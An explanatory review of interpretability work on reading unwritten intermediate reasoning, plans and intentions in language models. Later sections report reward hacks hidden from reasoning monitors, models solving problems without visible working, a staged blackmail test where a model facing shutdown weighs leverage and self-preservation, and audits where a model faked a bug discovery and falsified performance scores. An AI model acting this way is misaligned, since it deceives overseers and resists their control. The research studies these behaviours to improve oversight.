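Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the top answer became "6". An edit that merely damaged the activation could also have displaced "8", but it probably would not have produced "6", the number of legs on an ant.

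They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These rates probably understate how often the models use the intermediate conclusion, because a swap can also fail when the lens direction is inaccurate. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded less often on all three models, even though the task was the same. Names that take several tokens can also prevent a swap. The Jacobian lens can't swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, but the template lens can, and doing so changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

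If different computations use the same representation of a concept, one swap should change many answers. On prompts that mention France, swapping its representation for China's changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. Because France is named in the prompt, this tests how the model uses a concept, not whether it inferred one. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked 42 times out of 48, while number swaps never worked at normal strength.

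The formula suggests that the swap had little to exchange, because the number words were only weakly present along their lens directions beforehand. In general, swaps were more likely to succeed when the activation pointed more strongly along the original concept's direction. The model may handle small numbers outside the lens directions altogether, or it may represent them along directions that the lens gets slightly wrong.

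The intermediate conclusion can also be a decision. Another prompt lists past choices between A and B, ending in A, and describes the model as either happy or sad about the last outcome. The model then has to consider whether to repeat or switch, and answer with a single letter. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the lens shows "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The prompt names both strategies, so copying from it wouldn't explain why only the appropriate one is strong. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the two strategies, the answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

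Nanda finds this case particularly convincing, because representing either strategy at that full stop would not obviously help the model predict the next token. A similar swap changed the rhyme a model had planned for the end of a line.

### Ruling out a smuggled answer

The spider direction might contain part of the answer. If it overlapped with the direction for "8", and the ant direction overlapped with the direction for "6", the swap would change the answer directly, without the model having to look up the number of legs.

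Nanda considers a more elaborate version, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might represent Paris as roughly the sum of a French direction and a general "capital city" direction. It could then work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, and add the two. In symbols, if

Paris ≈ France + capital

Beijing ≈ China + capital

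then Beijing − Paris ≈ China − France. Exchanging the countries would push the activation the same way as exchanging the capitals, and the new answer would appear without any second step.

Under either explanation, swapping the intermediates should work at about the same depth as swapping the answers. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers, and the intermediate swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Over a stretch of layers, therefore, exchanging spider for ant works much better than exchanging 8 for 6, presumably because the model hasn't computed the 8 yet.

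This is good evidence against both explanations for a typical prompt on the Claude models, but it is less clear how far it extends to other models. In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found some prompts where the two swaps worked about equally well. On those prompts, a successful swap can't distinguish two-step reasoning from a more direct association.

Arithmetic provides a check that doesn't depend on timing. On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers separately replaced the intermediate values 21 and 42 in the earlier calculation, (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, with 63. Replacing 21 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Both swaps used the same replacement, so an answer hidden in the direction for 63 can't explain the different results. The model must have applied the remaining steps to 63 in each case.

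The earlier patching experiment on Opus 4.5 supports this without relying on the lens, because Gurnee and colleagues made the edits by averaging activations over many calculations with the same intermediate value.

Nanda is more cautious about swaps between languages. When Sonnet 4.5 gives the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model may find the opposite in a format close to English and then translate it. But words with the same meaning probably have similar directions in both languages, so the edit may also change the Chinese word directly.

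When the model writes freely after an edit, a change in its behaviour may also come from a missing word rather than a missing conclusion. Suppressing the direction for "test" makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it has written affects what it writes next. The two-hop swaps largely avoid this problem because researchers score the next token. Nanda accepts the study's main claim that models keep intermediate variables in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens gives useful access to it.

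### Comparing the verbalizable part with the rest

The lens is built from words, and a concept may have other representations that affect the output just as much. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues used as probes the averaged representations of unstated items that they had built earlier without the lens. They split each probe into a verbalizable part, which is an approximation of the probe built from 25 lens directions with no negative weights, and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically explained only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

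They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop prompts and counted how often the answer changed to fit the replacement:

| What the researchers exchanged | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Verbalizable part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, so later layers could not change them in response to the edit. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder mostly works indirectly, with later layers recomputing the concept from it and then representing the result in verbalizable form.

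The difference between the parts was larger when the model only had to name something it had been asked to think of, such as a sport. Swapping the verbalizable part put the replacement among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The verbalizable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

This makes it unlikely that the lens reads only a by-product, though the result partly follows from how the lens works. As Ostrow and colleagues showed, it favours directions with large and steady effects on the final layer, so splitting a concept along those directions tends to put much of its influence in one part. The model's weights show a related pattern, with an MLP in the middle layers amplifying lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But this sensitivity alone wouldn't make the model answer with China's capital when the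 researchers insert China, because a direction that merely promoted the word "China" would make the model write "China".

### When a task doesn't use what the lens shows

Gurnee and colleagues tested eight passages, including the Spanish one from earlier, where a swap changed the famous author but not the language of the continuation. The name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. When the model had to name the language or use it to answer another question, its answer matched the swapped-in language nearly every time. For example, it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro. But the swap hardly affected the continuations, and the model still detected a French sentence inserted in the Spanish passage.

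The researchers made this swap only at the question's tokens. The passage kept its original activations, so attention could still retrieve the language from there. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the record of "Spanish" that the lens finds in the question, but the continuation may still depend on such a record in the passage.

In the earlier task of continuing a passage with lines of fixed width, the lens showed almost no numbers across eleven passages unless a question called for them. When the researchers asked for the line length in one passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, at every position, and the answer changed to 65, close to the expected 66. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer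 from F to S, although the model never wrote a number.

The same swap didn't move the line breaks. This result adds little to the earlier finding that the numbers don't appear in the lens, because there is almost nothing to swap when neither number is present.

Whether a model uses a concept can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction between layers 38 and 54 (on the scale from 0 to 100) hardly affected the first task. In the second, it made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made "France" less likely in both tasks. The early representation seems to help the model avoid the word, while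 the late one helps produce it. Testing only the first task would have suggested that the early representation was unused.

### Tasks that survive ablation

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They spared the directions for the model's top ten next-token predictions, to avoid blocking the answer itself. When they used the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

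On ordinary text, the ablation usually changed the model's predictions much less. Where it did change them, the model stayed fluent but no longer inferred something it normally would have from the context. In one passage, it no longer inferred the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as before on five tasks, even under heavy ablation:

- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects
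- finding the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable English

On seven other tasks, it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation: two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation and writing sonnets. Ablation reduced performance on math word problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once, probably because the written steps replaced some it would otherwise have had to store internally.

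The researchers describe the tasks the model could still do as automatic and the others as flexible. These labels describe the results better than they predict them. For example, the study classes one-step factual recall as automatic, but performance on the trivia questions fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a new task will depend on the lens directions.

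The form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. The five surviving tasks ask for a choice, a judgement or words already in the passage, while most of the others require new text. The Jacobian lens also picks up words that the model may write several tokens later, and sparing next-token predictions doesn't necessarily protect these words. Some of the loss may therefore come from removing upcoming words rather than intermediate conclusions.

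### Attribution graphs

A swap tests a conclusion that someone has already decoded. An attribution graph works backwards from the output to estimate which internal features contributed to it, so it can also find steps that nobody thought to look for. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced a way to build these graphs using a replacement model, which is a copy of the language model with more interpretable features replacing the MLPs.

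For a given prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones, remove the weak connections, and manually group features with related meanings.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path that bypasses this two-step route.

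The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers then tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that prepare the model to name a capital but left the Texas features largely intact.

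The researchers also took California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this may be because they fit less naturally into the computation.

These results support the later lens swaps because the features came from a different method. However, the editing procedure guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the internal measurements, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answers as their main evidence. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said understanding a graph took a few hours of human work,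 even for prompts of only tens of words.

The shortcut also limits what we can conclude from a successful swap. Replacing Texas with California shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not that the model needs that route to answer "Austin."

Gurnee and colleagues later built attribution graphs from lens directions, which need no separate labelling because they already have words attached. On the arithmetic prompt, their graph showed a "doubled" direction feeding into 42. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the activations outside the lens directions. Replacing the "4" or "17" direction with another number's had essentially no effect, so the model seems to add 4 and 17 outside the lens directions, and the lens shows 21 only afterwards.

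## Reasoning that never appears in the written text

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that text with much less effort than it takes to fit a lens or run a swap. But a model may leave out a conclusion it used, or answer without writing any reasoning, so checking the text doesn't remove the need to read activations.

### When training penalises what a model writes

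Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not score the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

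Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then mean that the model used fewer telltale words, and anyone counting those words would have thought the penalty was working. The run was small and not part of any production model. At its end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks, so it was still worth reading.

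Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had reported in September that safety researchers suspected Astra could do this.

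This trend may be hard to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, meaning more accurate text prediction. That accuracy is the main goal of initial training, so the same progress that makes models more capable also makes their written reasoning less necessary.

### Meaningless tokens that improve answers

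Brauer and colleagues studied an extreme case in which the visible text contains no reasoning. They told two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to answer immediately, but put filler between the question and the answer. The filler was a row of dots, a count from one upwards or the letters of the alphabet. Each prompt also contained five solved examples with the same kind of filler. The table compares accuracy with and without filler.

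| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In the last task, the prompt defines variables with nonsense names. One of them, "bec", equals 50, another, "cad", is twice "bec" minus 21, and the question asks for twice "cad" minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring other variables that don't matter. It can't recall any of these values from training. (Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version.)

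Filler tokens, such as dots, give a model more positions at which to compute and store information, but not more depth. A later position can use only what earlier positions computed at lower layers, so the whole chain of steps still has to fit into one pass through the layers. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each written word carries a result back to the first layer. A dot also goes back to the first layer, but it carries no result because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

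The details fit this account. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because attention can't look ahead to the question from those positions. Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally, while scrambled sequences gave about ten points less. Longer filler helped more up to a point and then began to hurt. The effect isn't universal, though. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition. DeepSeek V3's net gain on two-fact addition was small because counting filler corrected its answers to 135 of the 1,500 questions but also made some right answers wrong.

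An overseer might worry more if models could produce such filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues tested whether Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, could do so. They showed it examples and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler as instructed in 71% of 1,300 attempts and wrote out its reasoning anyway in 1%. When it followed the instructions, its accuracy on systems of equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with counting, compared with 28.7% without filler. This shows that a model can use filler it has written, but not that it would write filler unprompted.

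### Both numbers but no sum

To find out what the filler positions do, Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Most of the attention from the position that produces the answer goes to the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, the share going to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that falls to 3–4%, and 13–18% goes to the filler. The filler positions in turn attend to the question and to one another. So information seems to travel from the question to the answer through the filler rather than directly.

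Attention weights show where information can flow but not what it is, so the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and position and checked whether the top-ranked number was one of the intermediate values. In two-fact addition, the first atomic number was most readable in the early filler tokens and the second later. Their sum became readable in the last layers, just before the answer. Without filler, the two atomic numbers were only weakly readable and not clearly separated.

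When the model answered wrongly, it had usually still retrieved both atomic numbers. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readouts from all the filler positions into one ranking of numbers per question. Both atomic numbers took the top two places in 34% of the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly and 55% of those it got wrong. The sum was among the top two in 21.7% of the correct cases and 2.0% of the wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures for the sum were 11.2% and 0.7%. The atomic numbers probably rank higher after a failure because the sum rarely takes one of the top two places.

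Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the facts and then fails to combine them. The retrieval is well supported, but the failure to combine is less certain because they looked only for the correct sum. If the model had added 74 and 6 and got 81, the correct sum would also be missing from the readout. The last layers also largely reflect the coming output, so they are unlikely to show the right number when the model is about to write a wrong one. Checking how often the wrong answer appears in the filler would show whether the model failed to add the numbers or added them incorrectly.

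The diagnosis also varies by task. When the models failed to give the right letter of a capital city, the readability of the city's name fell from 58% to 48% in DeepSeek V3 and from 58% to 42% in Kimi K2. In some of these cases, the model had apparently not found the city.

### A decoder without an answer key

The heatmaps behind these findings require knowing the right numbers in advance, which an auditor usually doesn't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a decoder that uses no labels and no training:

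1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each activation in the second half of the network.
3. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position over many questions of the same kind. This removes tokens that are always prominent, such as formatting.
4. Add up the differences over layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
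5. Give this list to a language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the model was thinking about.

For a token v, steps 3 and 4 amount to

score(v) = Σ [ p(v) − average of p(v) over questions ]

where the sum runs over layers and filler positions. (In practice the decoder keeps only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each point before adding.) One list began with the Chinese word for boron and "Neptune", and further down came "93", "5" and "Np". A reader who knows some chemistry can work out that the question was about boron, number 5, and neptunium, number 93. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

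The table shows how often the decoder recovered the intermediate on questions the model answered correctly. In the first column of figures, which uses no judge, a success means the intermediate is among the top two tokens of the relevant kind. For two-fact addition, those two tokens must be the two atomic numbers. The last column is based on the top two guesses of the better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

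| Task and model | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

With a judge, recovery ranges from 82% to 94%. The judge might achieve this by guessing what such questions usually involve, so the researchers gave it lists from other questions, and its accuracy fell to about 1%.

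Two further controls used two-fact addition. When the judge was given only the numbers on the list, accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge, so nearly all of the judge's contribution depends on the words. The other control kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, and accuracy fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues take this to mean that the judge selects from numbers in the activations rather than generating its own.

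But 39.2% is high for a list that contains neither correct number. The judge could hardly have guessed two atomic numbers that often by chance, so it must have seen the element names and supplied the numbers from memory. Those names are in the question, so in these cases the decoder recovered the question's wording and the judge did the intermediate step. Free-text decoders are hard to evaluate for the same reason. This problem could affect the letter task too, where a judge that sees the name of a state can supply its capital.

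The rates without a judge, 35% to 85%, are therefore a safer measure of what the activations contain. They are also strict, since both atomic numbers were among the top ten numbers in 76.5% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers. The systems of equations give the cleanest result, because they contain no names that could serve as clues and the judge adds almost nothing to the rate. In these problems, the value of the hidden variable was among the top two numbers 82% of the time.

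When the decoder's top result is wrong, it is usually another number from the same calculation. In the systems of equations, when the hidden variable wasn't ranked first, the next value in the chain was in 67% of cases, and the final answer was in another 14%. Such errors would matter little to an auditor who wants to know roughly what a model is working on, but an auditor who needs a specific value could easily report the wrong one.

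Step 3 would be difficult to use in ordinary monitoring because it averages over many questions with the same layout, and an agent's transcript has no comparable set. Skipping the step may be tolerable. In one set of two-fact questions, the judge's accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 73.8% without the subtraction. When the filler was counting, the subtraction sometimes did harm because it removed small numbers that were also part of the calculation. A bigger limitation is that every target is a number or a name that neither model had any reason to hide.

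### Transplanting the filler

The numbers in the filler could still be by-products that the answer doesn't depend on. To test this, Brauer and colleagues replaced the filler's part of the KV cache in one question, the target, with the same part from another question, the donor. The KV cache stores two vectors for each attention head at every position: a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give that position, and a value, which is the information they then receive.

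The one-fact addition test used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the target's ranking of next tokens. The donor's answer ranked first, and so became the model's answer, in only 13% of pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly.

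Results were similar for the systems of equations. Over 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the target's answer 34.7% of the time, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6.4% of cases. Most of the changes were therefore damage rather than a clean replacement of the target's answer with the donor's.

Full swaps are probably rare because the transplant does not change the target's question. The answer position can still attend to that question directly, and the information there conflicts with the donor's filler. The swaps of "spider" for "ant" worked far more often, but they changed every token position, so no unedited copy of the concept's lens directions remained. The transplants therefore show that the filler contributes to the answer, but not that the model relies only on the filler.

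The researchers then tested more precisely whether the numbers matter at the positions where the lens finds them. They used pairs of two-fact questions with 50 dots that shared one element and differed in the other. When the first element differed, transplanting all 53 filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens often showed the first number raised it by 65. Transplanting the other 41 moved it by 12 places and never produced a full swap. The result for the second number was similar, with 16 positions recovering 85% of the effect.

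The transplant results are the best evidence that the decoder reads something the model uses. A transplant moves everything stored at a position, so it can't prove on its own that the number caused the effect. But nearly all of the effect comes from the positions the decoder identifies, which would be surprising if the decoder were picking up by-products.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models can reason silently over more than one pass through their layers. Coconut and CODI train a model to feed its last vector back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Coconut starts from written reasoning and replaces the steps with vectors in stages. CODI has the model solve the same problems both in words and in vectors, and trains the activations just before the answer to match in both cases. Huginn, the looped model, repeats one block of layers before it produces each token.

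Unlike a dot, a vector fed back in at the bottom of the model can carry the result of the previous pass, so a model of this kind could work through a much longer chain without writing anything. Such models have mostly been small research models, but *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, like Huginn.

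Researchers have had some success reading such models. On the earlier word problem about a growing team, the logit lens recovered both intermediate values, 8 and 16, from a CODI model's hidden vectors. It is unsurprising that a vocabulary lens can work here, since these vectors come from the top of the network, where the unembedding would normally turn them into words. In related work cited by Brauer and colleagues, Zhu, Wang and Sui fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic tasks and found that trained hidden tokens could store the intermediate values the model would otherwise write.

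It is less clear that the vectors generally correspond to steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* reported that in long problems the logit lens recovered mostly the last intermediate value. Either the model skips steps when there are many of them, or it stores them in a form the lens can't read. An auditor who didn't already know the right intermediate values might not notice that some were missing, and might take the one that appears for the whole of the reasoning. The logit lens result for Huginn described earlier concerned a single unnamed word that stayed readable at every depth, so it provides no evidence that successive loops correspond to successive steps.

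A decoded number may also look like a step without being one, as with the "10" that the tuned lens returned on the team problem. Comparing the number with the correct calculation catches some such errors, but a wrong number can be a real step if the model itself made a mistake. A better check is to replace the vector that holds 8 with one from a problem in which the team has 9 members at that stage, and let the model recompute the later vectors. If the 8 was a real step, the number of new recruits should change from 16 to 18 and the answer from 24 to 27. If we instead keep the later vectors at their original values, the model should add 9 and 16 and answer 25. Seeing both results would be strong evidence that the 8 was a real step, whereas an answer of 24 in both cases would suggest that it was a by-product or that the model had another copy of it.

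### Answers that come before the working

If a model can solve a problem without writing, it may reach the answer before it writes out its reasoning. The systems of equations suggest how much can be read before any text appears. Brauer and colleagues ranked the numbers decoded from DeepSeek V3's filler positions, which all come before the answer. The table shows how often each value in the chain ranked first or in the top five on questions the model answered correctly.

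| Value | In the example | First | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 22% |
| First product | 100 | 3% | 42% |
| Hidden variable | 79 | 55% | 95% |
| Second product | 158 | 30% | 86% |
| Final answer | 129 | 6% | 65% |

The final answer was among the top ten numbers 80% of the time, but an auditor who picked the first number would have been right in only 6% of cases. "Readable" here therefore means that the answer is on a short list, along with the steps that lead to it.

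The order is different when the model writes its working. Brauer and colleagues compared 500 of these problems in three conditions. With no filler, the values appeared at the answer position, one after another at increasing depth. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of depth but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value became readable just before the token where the model wrote it. On this task, then, the model seems to compute each value shortly before writing it. However, these results are averages over the 500 problems, and they could hide a minority where DeepSeek V3 had the answer from the start, since it can solve 31% of such problems with no working.

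Other evidence suggests that useful information is often available early. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that activations from early in the written reasoning were more likely than later ones to correct a direct answer when patched in. These activations might contain the answer, or they might only help the model find it, for example by representing which method to use. Afzal and colleagues trained a probe that predicts, before the model has finished its written reasoning, whether that reasoning will succeed. This doesn't show that the probe reads the answer, because a probe can do well by recognising easy questions.

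How early an answer can be read probably depends on how hard the problem is. If a model can solve the problem in a single pass, the written steps may contribute nothing, and a readout at the end of the question could in principle reveal the answer before the model writes any of them. For harder problems, the answer doesn't exist until the model has written enough to work it out. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra raised the single-pass limit from six minutes to 40, which moves many problems from the harder group to the easier one.

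## Reading plans and intentions before they are acted on

If a model can reach an answer before it writes its working, it may also choose an action before it writes anything about it. Overseers would especially like to read these choices, but the model's output can confirm a reading only if the model carries out its plan, as it usually does in rhyming poems.

### Planned rhymes

In the couplet about the soldier, the Jacobian lens showed the rhyme "fight" before the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" along the lens directions, and the line then ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", which shows that the planned word affected the words leading up to it. The new rhyme alone would prove little,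 because the edit might simply have made "light" more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues had seen the same thing in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different final word and no simile.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, where an early position represents a later word, from backward planning, where that representation shapes the words in between. To change a planned rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they added a vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it:

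s = 1.5 · (average h over lines ending in "-ight" − average h over lines ending in "-ing")

Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the steering vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

A model could produce the new rhyme without planning it. The vector may only overwrite the model's record of how the first line sounds, which the model may then use when it reaches the end of the second. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the last word again. If a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" to prepare for "trick", it should often return to an "-ick"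 word even without the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. Models ending a line wherever a rhyme happens to fit may explain a little of this, but not why steering also changed words in the middle of the line.

A second task used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", where one takes "an" and the other "a". Steering at the question mark changed which noun the model answered with and also affected the article, which the model writes before the noun.

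### Predicting a whole response

A rhyme is only a few words away. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict features of entire responses from activations at the end of the prompt. Their probes, which were small neural networks, predicted six things:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a math solution
- the animal that would appear in a story
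- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model would take the right side on a factual claim

The probes beat random guessing on all six tasks in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and still did so on a second dataset for each task. But when Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate the length of their own responses, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat versions did only slightly better.

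But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt could also predict much about the response, just as word frequencies matched the probes for age and gender. A request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a capital city, and hard math problems take more steps than easy ones. Dong and colleagues also had the models always pick the most probable token, so each prompt led to exactly one response. In principle, the prompt's text is then enough to predict everything about the response, whether or not the model has decided anything yet.

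The animal in the story is probably the best candidate for a real plan, because a story prompt may not specify which animal to use. Steering the activation and checking whether a different animal appears would show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

As the models wrote their stories, the probes' accuracy fell and then rose again shortly before the animal appeared. Dong and colleagues suggest that models begin with an outline, attend to local details in the middle, and return to the plan near the end. But they seem to have trained the probes only on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may instead mean that the models store the information differently while they write.

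### The blackmail scenario

The best-studied case of a harmful intention is a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair, then learns that the same executive plans to shut the model down that day. The table shows what the Jacobian lens returned before the model wrote anything.

| What the model has just read | Words in the lens |
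|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black (from "blackmail"), compromise, scandal |
| The end of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| The shutdown announcement | threat, survival, self, preservation |
| A timestamp close to the shutdown | destruction, death, shutdown |
| The last token before its reply | leverage, threatening, murder, solution |

Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the scenario, so these words need not be signs of a plan to blackmail. One of them is "murder", which an email assistant could hardly carry out. The words are consistent with a model that has understood the situation and considered what someone in its position might do. A person who read the same emails would probably think of leverage too, without intending to use it.

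To test whether the suspicion that appeared in the lens as "fake" and "fictional" was keeping the model from attempting blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", from the middle layers at every token position. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180. If the edit had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the edited runs would be about 1 in 8,000. In most edited runs, the model still declined and argued that blackmail was wrong whatever happened to it.

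Nanda doubts that a changed conclusion explains all of this, since the edit also made it harder for the model to write sentences such as "this is clearly a test". He suspects deleting those words from the model's vocabulary would also have reduced stated awareness substantially.

He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports him. The model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the unedited runs and 175 of the edited ones. If only the missing sentence mattered, both groups should have the same blackmail rate of about 7%, which would mean nearly four attempts among the 52 and about a 2% chance of seeing none. But the two groups may differ in other ways, for example if most of the 52 runs came from one or two versions of the scenario. A cleaner experiment would edit the activations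 only while the model reads the emails, not while it writes.

### What the lens added to audit transcripts

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it in a range of staged and realistic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues ran the lens on four transcripts in which the model had behaved badly.

| What the model did | Words in the lens | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, inserted one and presented it as a discovery | panic, fake | At the comma where it changed course, then at the verb "add" |
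| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic | As it typed the false values, and in the sentence where it decided to do so |
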